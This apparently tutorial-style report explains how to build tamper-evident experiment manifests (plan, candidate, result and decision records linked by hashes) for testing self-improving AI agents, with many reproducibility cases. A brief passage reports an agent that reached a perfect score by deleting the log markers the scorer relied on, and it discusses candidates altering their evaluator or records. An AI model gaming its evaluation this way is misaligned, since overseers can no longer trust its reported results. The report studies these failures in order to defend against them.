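# Experiment manifests for evaluating self-improving AI systems

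## What a self-improvement experiment is and what its manifest contains

A self-improving AI system changes part of itself, tests the changed version and keeps the change if the test goes well. Most current examples are agents, which are programs that give a large language model tools and a task and let it work through many steps. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats an agent as a model plus the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. Some systems update the model, which is slow. Others update the surrounding software, which engineers often call the harness. Updating the harness is typically faster and easier to undo because it means editing text and code.

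An experiment manifest is the set of linked, fixed records that identify an experimental result and everything it depends on. For a result such as "the new version scores 58%", the manifest records which version was tested, on which tasks, with which model, under whose scoring rule and compared with what. Later changes to these records can be detected.

### The loop

Self-improvement experiments go round four steps.

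1. Choose a parent, an existing version of the system to build on.
2. Propose a mutation, one change to the parent's prompts, tools, code or settings. The changed version is the candidate.
3. Run the candidate on test tasks and score its work. The fixed material for a task (instructions, starting files, expected answer, checks) is a fixture. The evaluator is whatever does the scoring: a program, a model or a person.
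4. Keep the candidate or reject it. A candidate that stays can become a parent in its turn, and the chain of parents and mutations behind any version is its lineage.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this loop to a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such a proof for realistic systems, so Zhang and colleagues used benchmark scores instead. Records matter so much here because the whole case for a change is a test result, which is of little use to a reader who cannot tell what ran.

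The run began with one agent, equipped with a command shell and a file editor, and built up an archive of every working agent that descended from it. To pick parents, the program gave each archived agent a weight:

```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(-10(a - 0.5)))  x  1 / (1 + n)
```

Here *a* is the share of tasks that the agent solved and *n* is the number of its children that could still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and only agents with a perfect score are excluded. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. A childless agent that solves 20% gets about 0.047, so the program picks the stronger agent roughly ten times as often. Once the stronger agent has four children that can still edit code, its weight drops to 0.1 and the program picks it only about twice as often.

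A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then read the parent's log from a failed task and described one general improvement. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote that improvement into its own code. Candidates were tested in stages to save money. Every candidate got 10 tasks, those that could still edit code got 50 more, and those that solved over 40% of the 60 and ranked in the archive's top two got another 140. To stay in the archive, a candidate only had to run and still be able to edit code. Weak candidates therefore remained available as parents, and the final best agent's lineage includes two versions that scored below their parents.

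After 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. In a run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The accumulated changes were ordinary engineering, such as viewing a file by line range, replacing one string instead of overwriting the whole file, and retrying when a patch was empty. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

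The loop in that experiment is still in use, although the models are long out of date. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that picks parents by nearly the same formula, with the midpoint moved from 0.5 to the average of the three best scores so far. *RSIHub* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds four newer methods on one shared framework, whose cycle also runs from selecting a parent to deciding whether the child may become one.

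### Where an ordinary log falls short

A log of dates, settings and scores is enough for testing a fixed program, because the program doesn't change between entries and doesn't affect the test or the log. Neither assumption holds for a self-improving system.

The first case is a changing program. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined the archive that Zhang and colleagues released, which covers the main SWE-bench run and two comparison runs, with 245 agent versions and 6,006 evaluations in total. Zhang and colleagues had reported 50.0% for the full system, 39.0% for a variant in which the original agent made all the edits, and 23.0% for a variant that kept only its latest version. The percentages alone don't show that the full system was tested on more than three times as many tasks as either variant. The counts are 100 of 200 tasks, 23 of 59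 and 14 of 60.

Zhang and colleagues set out to publish everything, including code changes, prompts, configurations and logs. From this material, Ding and colleagues could confirm that the archive's best agent solved 100 of 200 tasks, against 87 for the runner-up. But they could not reconstruct the staged gate, the rule for moving candidates up to the larger test, because the recorded history conflicts with the threshold in the released code.

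The other broken assumption is that the system does not interfere with its own evaluation. Wang and colleagues treat this as an attribution problem, because an apparent gain becomes ambiguous if a method can alter the conditions of measurement by changing its evaluation, or rewrite the evidence by changing its record keeping. The interference can be indirect. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that a candidate can affect later evidence just by changing a prompt or the format of the output that the evaluator reads. In a cruder case, from a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one agent reached a perfect score by removing the log markers that the score relied on.

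In Ganesan's figures, 39 of 104 recorded runs beat their parent's score, but 8 of those 39 gains were due wholly or partly to a scorer that Ganesan later fixed. In such a project, a log entry of "beat its parent" means little unless it also identifies the version of the scorer.

The usual remedy is to limit a mutation to a fixed set of files and settings, called the mutable surface, and keep the tests, evaluator and records outside it. *L3M* (2026), a design for self-improving agents, requires someone other than the optimiser to hold the evaluation criteria. Ganesan puts the scorers, hidden test data, archive and budget into a kernel that the agent cannot write to. The kernel also logs tool calls directly, so the log doesn't depend on the agent's report.

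A boundary protects the evidence during a run, but it does little to help an outsider who arrives later and did not see it enforced. That person can check only the documents, which therefore have to cover the changes as well as the scores. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) argues that self-modification is dangerous on conventional architectures because it is invisible and irreversible. It proposes storing each modification as an event in the same log as everything else, so that people can trace it and undo it. The paper presents this architecture but does not test a self-improving agent on it.

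### Hashes, digests and signatures

A manifest must identify exact things, such as a particular set of test files or version of the agent's code. File names and version numbers aren't enough, because anyone can edit a file without changing its name. A manifest can instead use a hash function, which takes a string of bytes of practically any length, from one line of text to a whole code repository packed into a file, and returns a short output of fixed length called a digest. The same bytes always give the same digest. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies several hash functions, including SHA-256, which returns a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters.

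NIST calls a hash function secure when it is computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given digest or to find two different messages that share a digest. The first condition prevents someone from taking the published digest of a hard test set and constructing an easier set to match it. The second prevents someone from preparing a hard and an easy version with the same digest, getting the hard one approved and running the easy one. With a secure function, changing even one character of a file will almost certainly change the digest, so anyone who recomputes it can detect the substitution.

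A digest identifies bytes, but it doesn't show whether those bytes are good tests or true statements. It is useful only to someone who has a trustworthy copy of it. *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* (2026), which describes a record-keeping method for mathematical research, notes that hashes reveal changes only when compared with digests that somebody has preserved. If one person can replace both the file and the only copy of its digest, a passing check doesn't show that the file is unchanged. Equal content in slightly different bytes also gives different digests, so people first agree on a canonical form, which is one fixed way of writing the data down.

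A digital signature ties a digest to a signer. The signer has two matching keys, a private one kept secret and a public one anyone may have. Software computes the document's digest and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. A recipient computes the digest of the received copy and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that digest. An older edition of the *Secure Hash Standard*, based on the 160-bit function SHA-1, describes using the digest both to make the signature and to verify it.

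A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed those bytes, but not when they signed, whether they read the content carefully, or whether it is correct. An attestation is a signed statement about an item identified by its digest, such as a reviewer's approval of a particular candidate.

### Four records and the order of writing them

The team writes the plan record first, before any test runs. It lists the materials, tools, model, scoring rule, limits and number of runs. It should also state how large a gain must be to count, because a team that picks its threshold after seeing the scores can nearly always find one that its preferred version meets. Lonkar therefore wants the metrics, comparison version and margins settled before anyone sees test outcomes. Ding and colleagues sealed their protocols, code and inputs in pushed commits before collecting confirmatory data, and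 wrote down in advance that they expected negative results.

The team then writes a candidate record for each changed version before testing it, naming the parent, the change and the identity of the resulting code. If somebody sees part of the results and adjusts the code, the adjusted version is a new candidate and needs its own record. According to Lonkar, it also needs fresh test data, or a statistical method that explicitly allows for reusing the old data. Some projects require more. In Ganesan's system, the agent that proposes an edit must state its evidence, the cause it suspects and the fixes it predicts, and the kernel later compares those predictions with the scores on individual tasks.

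The result record, written after the runs, contains what the team observed and refers back to the plan record and the candidate records. The equivalent entry in Wang and colleagues' framework links the candidate, its parent and the improvement method's settings to fingerprints of the evaluator and the task set, along with trials, score and costs. The result record should also include crashed and unfinished runs, and it should note gaps in the information. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026), on coding agents that do research, recommends marking a hash nobody knows or an alternative nobody tested as unknown.

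The last part of the manifest is the decision record, which states whether the new version was adopted, who or what rule decided, and which result the decision was based on. It should be separate from the result record because the same result can support opposite decisions under different rules. In a case from Ganesan, the system had written itself four pieces of advice from earlier runs. The version with the advice scored 0.944 on the tasks in use, against the parent's 0.927, and both scored 1.000 on a held-out split, meaning tasks kept away from the improvement process. The gate rejected the new version because it cost 2.02 times as much to run and the limit was 1.5. Ganesan notes that whether such a gain is worth double the cost is a question of policy, and that with a single run the gain was within noise anyway. Under Ganesan's rule, gains above 0.3 are also held for human review because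 they are suspiciously large.

The manifest needs separate plan, candidate, result and decision records. A single file with four headings would be simpler, but if the team fixed it before the runs, it could not hold the results, and if the team left it open until the end, nobody could show that the scoring rule was written before the scores. A file also cannot contain its own digest, because adding the digest changes the file's bytes and therefore its digest. With a secure hash function, searching for a version in which the two agree is hopeless. Each record's digest has to be stored elsewhere, and the obvious place is the record that comes after it. Candidate records cite the digest of the plan record, the result record cites the digests of the plan and candidate records, and the decision record cites the digest of the result record.

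These citations make tampering laborious. If someone changes one word of the plan record, its digest no longer matches the one in the result record, so they must also rewrite the result record, the decision record and every copy that other people hold. The citations also show that the plan record is older than the result record, because nobody can cite the digest of a plan that does not exist yet. But a team could still write a flattering plan after running the tests and seeing the scores, and every digest would match if it then wrote a result record citing that plan. Ruling that out requires a date from outside the team's control, such as a timestamp from an independent service.

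Finished records must never be edited, even to fix a mistake. A correction goes in a new record that identifies the one it replaces, and the old record stays where it was.

### An invented example

Suppose a small team runs a coding agent that repairs bugs and may edit its own prompts and tools. In one round, the agent proposes six edits, and the team applies each one separately to the same parent, producing six candidates. The team tests each version on 50 tasks, with 3 trials per task because the model's answers vary. That makes 150 trials per version, or 1,050 for the parent and six candidates together.

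The parent passes 75 of its 150 trials, or 50%. The best candidate, from the fourth edit, passes 87 of 150, or 58%. That edit instructs the agent to run the project's existing tests before handing in a patch. Under the plan record, a candidate must pass at least 10 more trials than the parent and get a human reviewer's approval. This one passes 12 more, and the reviewer approves it.

In the table, labels from D1 to D9 stand in for the long strings that real digests would be.

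| Record | Its digest | What it holds | What it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | D1 | 50 tasks, 3 trials each; the model, harness and evaluator; the pass rule; the 10-pass margin and the need for a reviewer's approval | Digests of the parent's code and the test materials |
| Candidate (six records, one per edit) | D2 to D7 | The parent, the edit and the identity of the changed version; the fourth edit has D5 | D1, and digests of the parent's and the candidate's code |
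| Result | D8 | Parent 75 of 150; fourth candidate 87 of 150; lower scores for the other five | D1 and D2 to D7 |
| Decision | D9 | Adopt the fourth candidate; the reviewer's name; the rule from the plan | D5 and D8 |

Every record except the plan and the decision contains the label D1. The plan record could not contain its own label, and the decision record cites D8, which leads to the plan. A reader who starts from the decision can therefore follow the citations back to the exact task files. The manifest has to include the five losing candidates because the best of six attempts owes more to luck than a single attempt would, and a reader who saw only the winner could not allow for that.

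Suppose the team discovers a month later that the evaluator misread one trial. It leaves the original result record, D8, unchanged and writes a new one, with digest D10, that gives the correct count and states that it replaces D8. The decision record still cites D8, so anyone can see which figures the reviewer saw. If the correction affects the decision, the reviewer writes a new decision record that cites D10.

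### Replay, rerun and replication

People check a finished experiment in several ways and do not agree on what to call them. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for storing evidence of agent runs, notes that "replay" is used both for feeding recorded inputs to a live model and for reconstructing a run from stored outputs. These checks test different things, so each needs its own name.

A replay recomputes scores and statistics from stored outputs without calling the model again. In the invented example, this means applying the evaluator to the stored work from all 1,050 trials and counting the results. The counts should be exactly 75 and 87. If they are not, something is wrong with the records, the evaluator or the computer it runs on. Even a replay depends on the environment in which the checks run. Ding and colleagues replayed 1,929 evaluations six times each by rerunning the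 tests on patches that agents had produced earlier. In 23 cases all six repeats contradicted the archived verdict, and 7 of those 23 disagreements disappeared on a second machine.

A rerun repeats the same experiment with fresh model calls, so its numbers should be similar to the original ones but would match exactly only by coincidence. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly ran unchanged agents under the same settings, outside their framework, pairs of runs disagreed on 12.0% to 18.9% of the tasks. A rerun of the fourth candidate might produce 83 passes or 90, and neither result would mean the original count of 87 was wrong.

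Running new trials of the fourth candidate tests that candidate, while restarting the whole loop tests the improvement process. The restarted loop may well produce a different set of six edits; Ganesan warns that repeating a session will produce different proposals. *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* similarly distinguishes running saved programs on fixed inputs, which can be reproducible, from starting a new investigation from the original state, which may take another path.

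Replication tests the same claim independently, with other people, code or tasks. In the invented example, the claim might be that coding agents do better when they run a project's existing tests before submitting a patch, and a second team could test it with its own agent and 50 tasks. Zhang and colleagues did this in part when they tested the best agent from their SWE-bench run on Polyglot, where it solved 28.9% of the tasks and the starting agent solved 14.2%. The tasks were new to that lineage, but the team and code were the same, so a flaw in their harness could have affected both results.

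## Recording the test materials, tools, model and environment

The plan record is the part of the manifest that describes the test, so anyone who wants to replay, rerun or replicate an experiment starts there. It covers whatever stays the same for the parent and every candidate. Anything a mutation may change, such as the agent's prompts, belongs in the candidate records.

An entry is exact if a stranger could use it to obtain the same thing and to check that it is the same. A digest is exact for files, and a number with its unit is exact for most settings. Some inputs can only be described, especially a model that runs on another company's servers. The plan record should mark those entries as inexact.

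For the invented team with 50 tasks and six candidates, the plan record might look like this:

```
tasks        50 task IDs, each with the digest of its folder and its split
evaluator    test script, by digest; a trial passes only if every test passes
judge model  none
harness      commit ID, no uncommitted changes; container image, by digest
packages     lock file with exact versions, by digest
model        provider, dated model name, API endpoint (inexact)
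settings     temperature 1.0; reasoning effort high; 8,192 output tokens per call
seeds        17, for the order of trials; the provider accepts no seed
limits       30 minutes; 2 CPUs; 4 GB of memory guaranteed, 12 GB maximum;
             no internet access from the agent's container
retries      one, and only after an infrastructure error
trials       3 per task and version, 1,050 in all, in shuffled order
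stopping     after trial 1,050; no verdict if infrastructure errors
             exceed 5% for any version
pass rule    at least 10 more passes than the parent, and a reviewer's approval
```

### Tasks, starting files and answers

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line work. Each task is a folder with an instruction, a container environment (an isolated package of software in which a program runs) and a test script, according to *Terminal-Bench*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many such tests. The digest should cover the whole folder, including the expected answers. eval-toolkit's *Reproducibility*, the guide to a Python library that writes manifests, recommends hashing the raw files, because a digest taken after preprocessing hides any preprocessing bugs.

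The record should also list every task by its identifier and split, because a benchmark's name and task count don't show which tasks were used. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a security layer for agents on fixed subsets of eight benchmarks. For one benchmark, they first used the top forty rows of each run file instead of the forty trajectories on their frozen list. They later withdrew the resulting figure of 65 completed user tasks out of 280. On the listed trajectories, the complete system finished 84. Only the list of identifiers distinguishes the two selections, which have the same size and come from the same benchmark.

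A benchmark can also change while its name stays the same. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch released a second version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4, the hardest tier. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems were corrected or removed, which matches the 42% in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43, so solving 40 problems would score 80% on the old tier and 93% on the new one. Because the problems are unpublished, outsiders cannot hash them, and a plan record has to rely on the version label unless Epoch publishes a digest.

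Even an exact identifier can point to a bad task. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro because SWE-bench Verified had become contaminated, meaning that its material had appeared in models' training data. In July, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, or roughly 220, were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that the tasks come from real software projects and that many were too strict, too vague or misleading as tests.

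Suppose the invented team's 50 tasks had the same rate of faults, and nobody could pass the 15 broken ones. Those tasks would take up 45 of each version's 150 trials. Of the other 105, the parent would have passed 75 (71%) and the fourth candidate 87 (83%), so the gain would be 11 points instead of 8. A reader can make that correction only if the plan record identifies the tasks and the result record has a score for each.

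A task's starting files can contain the answer. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A record of only the visible source files would leave out those histories, so the team has to either include the history in the digest or remove it before hashing.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed the defects, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. This result is less reassuring for comparing two versions in a self-improvement experiment, where parent and candidate differ by one edit and a few points, than for a leaderboard of quite different agents.

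### The evaluator

The evaluator entry needs the digest of the scoring program and the rule that turns its output into a pass or a fail. Without them, readers can't rule out that a gain came from the scorer, as some did in Ganesan's project.

The plan can also require control runs to test the evaluator before it scores the real runs. In *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran five code tasks with a known correct patch, which should pass, and an empty patch, which should fail. The controls at first gave wrong results because the harness had not put the official tests in place before applying the patches, a fault that no digest would have revealed. After the repair, all five correct patches passed and all five empty ones failed, and the researchers recomputed 31 rows of results.

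If the judge is a model, the plan record needs the same details about it as about the tested model, plus the judge's prompt. Li and colleagues record the judge model, its temperature and the digest of its prompt, fix the rule for combining verdicts, and forbid editing labels by hand. They publish no figures on how often the judge agrees with other raters, so readers can't tell how good it was.

### Harness, packages and container

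The clearest recent case of a harness changing a score is GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

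The two runs also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. The 62.7% run used maximum effort and the 99.9% run used high effort. With high effort in both harnesses, the scores are 54.8% and 99.9%. The adapter run still reached 96.7% with effort set to none.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game again and again.

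Press coverage then showed how leaving out the harness misleads readers. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier model's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the gap reflected both a better model and a different harness.

People can reasonably disagree about which harness to use. ARC Prize wants one minimal interface so that it can compare models from different companies, while OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products. Whichever harness is used, the plan record has to identify it by commit and list every setting that affects the model's input, such as how much history the harness includes, what it cuts when the history grows too long, and whether it keeps earlier reasoning.

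A harness's name alone doesn't identify exactly what was run, even when everyone uses the same harness. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes testing all models with the same agent program on a framework called Harbor. During the first large runs, CAIS found faults in Harbor and contributed fixes, so "run on Harbor" could mean the version before or after those fixes.

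A commit ID identifies only committed code, so if somebody edits a file and runs the test without committing, the ID won't match the code that ran. eval-toolkit therefore stores a flag for uncommitted changes and advises anyone repeating a run to stop if the flag is set. Even if the flag is unset, the environment may differ between runs, because operating-system packages and dependency versions can change while the commit stays the same.

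Dependencies are the other libraries that the harness and the tasks need. To record them exactly, the manifest should include a lock file, which lists each package and its exact version, and the digest of the container image. An image's tag, such as "latest", is not enough, because its publisher can point the tag at a new image at any time. Buchanan and colleagues observe that task environments drift after release when outside dependencies change. This can happen even with a fixed image if a task downloads packages while it runs, so the team should also store those packages or pin their versions.

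Chemigram's *ADR-047 — Run manifests for eval reproducibility* (2026), a design note from a project for photo-editing agents, gives the practical reason for recording these details. If a new prompt scores higher, the developers want to know whether the prompt was better, whether somebody upgraded the model that day, or whether the photo editor had a new release. Their manifest has a field for each of these. It identifies prompts by labels such as "v3", so somebody could edit a prompt without changing its label. The manifest also contains the commit ID and a flag for uncommitted changes, so a careful reader could detect such an edit.

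### SLSA provenance: how a tool came to be

A reader who downloads the container image and gets the right digest still cannot tell whether the image matches the published source code. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard for recording that link. As Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, summarises it, SLSA provenance covers the following:

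- the subject, meaning the artifact that the build produced
- the builder, meaning the system that ran the build
- the build definition and its parameters
- the dependencies that went into the build

When the builder signs this information, it becomes an attestation. For the invented team's harness, the provenance would link the image's digest to a commit, a build service, a build script and a list of packages. A reader would verify the signature, check that the image digest in the attestation matches the one in the plan record, and read the source code at that commit.

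Provenance doesn't show that the experiment used the image, and Koch warns against treating it as proof that software meets its requirements or that a person with authority approved it. Provenance is also only as trustworthy as the builder. In a self-improvement experiment, the build service and its signing key must therefore be outside the mutable surface. Otherwise, the agent could alter a tool and still obtain valid provenance for it.

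### The model and its settings

A team that runs the model on its own machines can hash the files containing the model's weights (its learned numbers) and the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model. Li and colleagues also fix the version of the serving software, the hardware, the quantization (how coarsely the software stores the weights) and how the model is split across processors. Even then, the outputs may still differ. According to eval-toolkit, common low-precision arithmetic gives different raw outputs on different generations of Nvidia processors, whatever settings the user chooses. This usually changes an overall score only slightly.

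The settings entry needs the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word), the output limit, the reasoning effort and anything else sent with the request. Effort alone can change the score substantially. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. It scored 35.2% with effort set to none, so readers can't fill in a missing value by assuming that more effort means a higher score.

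A model behind an API is the hardest entry in the plan record because the user only exchanges text with the provider's servers and never has the model files to hash. Published manifests reflect this difficulty. Zhong and colleagues accept a "hosted-model reference" in place of an identifier and ask for a revision and a tokenizer hash only when available. Chemigram's example gives a provider and a model name. Some ways of filling the gap are better than others, but all of them are weak.

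**Dated version.** Many providers offer both a general name, which is reassigned to newer models over time, and a dated name for one release. The team should request the dated name and record it exactly in the manifest. This prevents an announced upgrade from changing the model during the experiment. But it depends on the provider keeping its promise not to change the release, and that promise may not cover the serving software, numerical precision, hidden instructions or safety filters around the model.

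**Response metadata.** An API's reply usually contains the name of the model that served the request and a request identifier, and some APIs add a code for the server configuration. The plan record should require the harness to save all of these. If the configuration code changes partway through the evaluation, the team knows that something changed on the provider's side, but a constant code doesn't rule out changes the provider didn't report. The request identifier is useful mainly to the provider, because outsiders can't use it to look anything up.

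To detect changes to the model, the team can send a fixed set of prompts before, during and after the runs and compare the answers. This is the only check here that doesn't depend on what the provider reports, and it needs many prompts. If a silent update changed one answer in 20 and the model were otherwise perfectly repeatable, 20 prompts would miss the update 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), and 100 prompts would miss it less than 1% of the time. Real models vary from call to call, so the team must also measure how much answers vary when the model hasn't changed. Matching answers never prove that the model is the same, and the prompts cannot recover a model that the provider has withdrawn.

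When the team compares parent and candidate, shuffling the trials protects it better than any of these records. If it ran the parent on Monday and the candidates on Thursday, an update on Wednesday would look like the effect of an edit. With all 1,050 trials in shuffled order, the update would affect every version about equally. Shuffling also helps with slower drift. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions pass rates that seemed to change with the time of day, probably because the API was slower at busy hours, though Anthropic had not measured this formally.

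Users of a hosted model can't inspect its training data either, so they can't rule out that the model has seen the answers. *Manifest schema*, the reference page of a project that uses eval-toolkit, requires one of three labels for each model or program that the project uses as a reference scorer: verified as disjoint from the test data, suspected of contamination, or "vendor_black_box", which means that nobody outside can tell. A provider's published knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, helps somewhat. In its evaluations on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI notes that every known solution is later than the latest published cutoff of any model tested.

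### Seeds, limits, retries and the number of trials

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence. The plan record should list each seed with what it controls, because "seed 42" alone can make a run look repeatable when it isn't. According to the eval-toolkit guide, some libraries seed themselves when a program loads them, before the user's seed takes effect, and in PyTorch the helper processes that load data must be seeded separately. If a hosted model accepts no seed, the recorded seed may control only the order of the trials.

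Limits on time, memory and processors can change a score as much as a mutation does. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource configurations with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest configuration gave each container exactly the recommended resources and killed it as soon as it exceeded them, while the loosest had no cap. The score rose by 6 percentage points from strictest to loosest (p < 0.01), and the share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

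Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources reduced crashes to 2.1%, but the change in score stayed within noise (p = 0.40) because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, crashes fell by another 1.6 percentage points and the score rose by almost 4, so the agents were solving tasks they could not solve before, for example by installing large libraries or running test suites that need a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Anthropic tested its own models and had not rigorously tested others.

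Six percentage points of 150 trials is 9 passes, and the invented team's margin is 10 passes. If the parent ran under a strict memory cap and the candidates ran under none, that difference alone could account for nearly all of the margin. Equal limits make the comparison fair, but the result still depends on what the limits are. The winning edit tells the agent to run the project's existing tests before submitting a patch, which takes memory and time, so under a tight cap it might have no effect or even do harm.

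Anthropic recommends stating two memory figures, the amount the system guarantees to the container and the higher amount at which it kills the container. If the two are the same, a brief spike in memory use can kill the container. The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Time limits also need a description of the hardware. Epoch's FrontierMath prompt gives exact versions for its mathematics libraries and a limit of 30 seconds for each piece of code, but describes the machine only as typical commodity hardware for 2025. The amount of computation that finishes in 30 seconds could differ considerably between machines that fit that description.

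The network entry should list which addresses the agent can reach. When tasks come from real open-source projects, the official fix is often online, so a score from an agent with unrestricted internet access may partly measure its ability to find that fix.

A retry policy defines which failures are retried. Li and colleagues' technical failures include timeouts that persist after the permitted retries, broken sandboxes and malformed evaluator output. They move any result with more than 5% of these failures out of their main table. Without a fixed policy, a team can unintentionally favour one version. At Anthropic's strictest error rate, about 9 of 150 trials would crash. If the team counted the parent's crashes as failures but retried the candidate's, and half the retries passed, the candidate would gain about four passes from the retries alone.

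The number of trials belongs in the manifest together with the stopping rule. Epoch's Erdős evaluations give each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, an automated attacker stopped at its first success or after 50 episodes. Both rules help a reader interpret the score. Without a rule, a team can keep adding trials until the system it favours is ahead, and readers can't tell this from the final count. A number fixed in advance can still be too small. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, examined agents that had each attempted 89 tasks at least five times, and found that 24 of the 25 gaps between agents with adjacent ranks were statistical noise.

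### What published manifests include

The table compares the fields that three published designs list. The eval-toolkit column includes the third version of its schema.

| Input | Zhong and colleagues | Li and colleagues | eval-toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Digest of the task manifest; repository commit where relevant | Benchmark commit and data revision | File digests; dataset commit |
| Evaluator | Evaluator version | Judge model, prompt digest and temperature | No separate field |
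| Harness | Versions of the action-generating program, its parser and the replay software | Repository commit; agent and adapter revisions | Commit; flag for uncommitted changes |
| Environment | Snapshot or image digest | Container digest; hardware and serving software | Versions of Python and libraries; platform; processor |
| Model | Identifier; revision and tokenizer hash when available | Provider, model and revision | Model commit on the Hugging Face hub |
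| Settings | Digest of the prompt template; label for the operating setting | Digest of the policy configuration | Digest of the whole configuration |
| Seeds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time or cost | Budget | Time and tokens used | Time used |
| Memory limit | No field | No field | No field |
| Failed runs | Errors and retries in the event log | Technical-failure code | No field |

None of the three has a field for the memory limit, although a team could put the limit in its general configuration. The eval-toolkit guide also notes that the library can't work out how many training runs or what range of settings a team tried, so people have to supply both.

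Fields with the same name may hold different things. In the eval-toolkit guide, "data_hashes" contains the digests of input files. In *Manifest schema*, from the project that uses the library, the same field contains the digests of output files such as tables of predictions. A plan record should therefore include a definition of each field as well as its value.

Only Zhong and colleagues have a label for the operating setting, which covers the conditions around a run. They compared two controllers, programs that manage a batch of web-agent runs. Controller A discards invalid or outdated samples, and controller B changes how many agents run at once when the evaluator's queue grows. Under clean conditions on one serving system, A scored 0.052 and B scored 0.045. Under a moderate live load, A fell to 0.035 and B stayed at 0.045. The order reversed in all 12 tested combinations of serving system,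 seed and budget. The sample is small, with nine tasks, but a team that recorded everything except the load could adopt the wrong controller.

Zhong and colleagues also turn their fields into a rule for which runs may support a number in a paper. A run qualifies only if it has all of the following:

- a task manifest that the software can find and read
- a declared driver, their term for the program that generates the actions
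- a complete trace from start to finish
- a final verdict from the evaluator
- the versions of the release and the record format
- the information needed for replay

The run must also not be marked as using stand-in data to test the software. (They call this data "fixtures", a narrower use of the word than in this report.) Rejected runs stay in the archive with the reason they were rejected.

Of 2,114 runs in their index, the rule admitted 930 and excluded 1,184. Most of the excluded runs, 913, had no mark as evidence for the paper, and the other 271 were stress tests without the labels that their claims required. A team that chose which runs to mark after seeing the scores could drop the bad ones and still pass every check, so the plan record has to state in advance which runs will count.

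An admitted run also isn't necessarily good evidence for every claim. The 930 admitted runs include 640 by locally hosted Qwen models, which didn't solve the task in any of them. Zhong and colleagues use those runs to report response times, token costs and invalid actions, but not to draw conclusions about the models' capability.

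## Computing digests that identify the right thing

Many entries in the plan record are digests. A team can compute a digest correctly and still identify the wrong thing, for instance by hashing a file that the harness never reads or leaving out a setting that changes the scores. Hashing takes one command, but the full procedure has five steps, and most mistakes happen before or after the hashing.

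1. Collect the content, meaning every byte that the entry should cover.
2. Put it in canonical form, so that equal content always becomes the same bytes.
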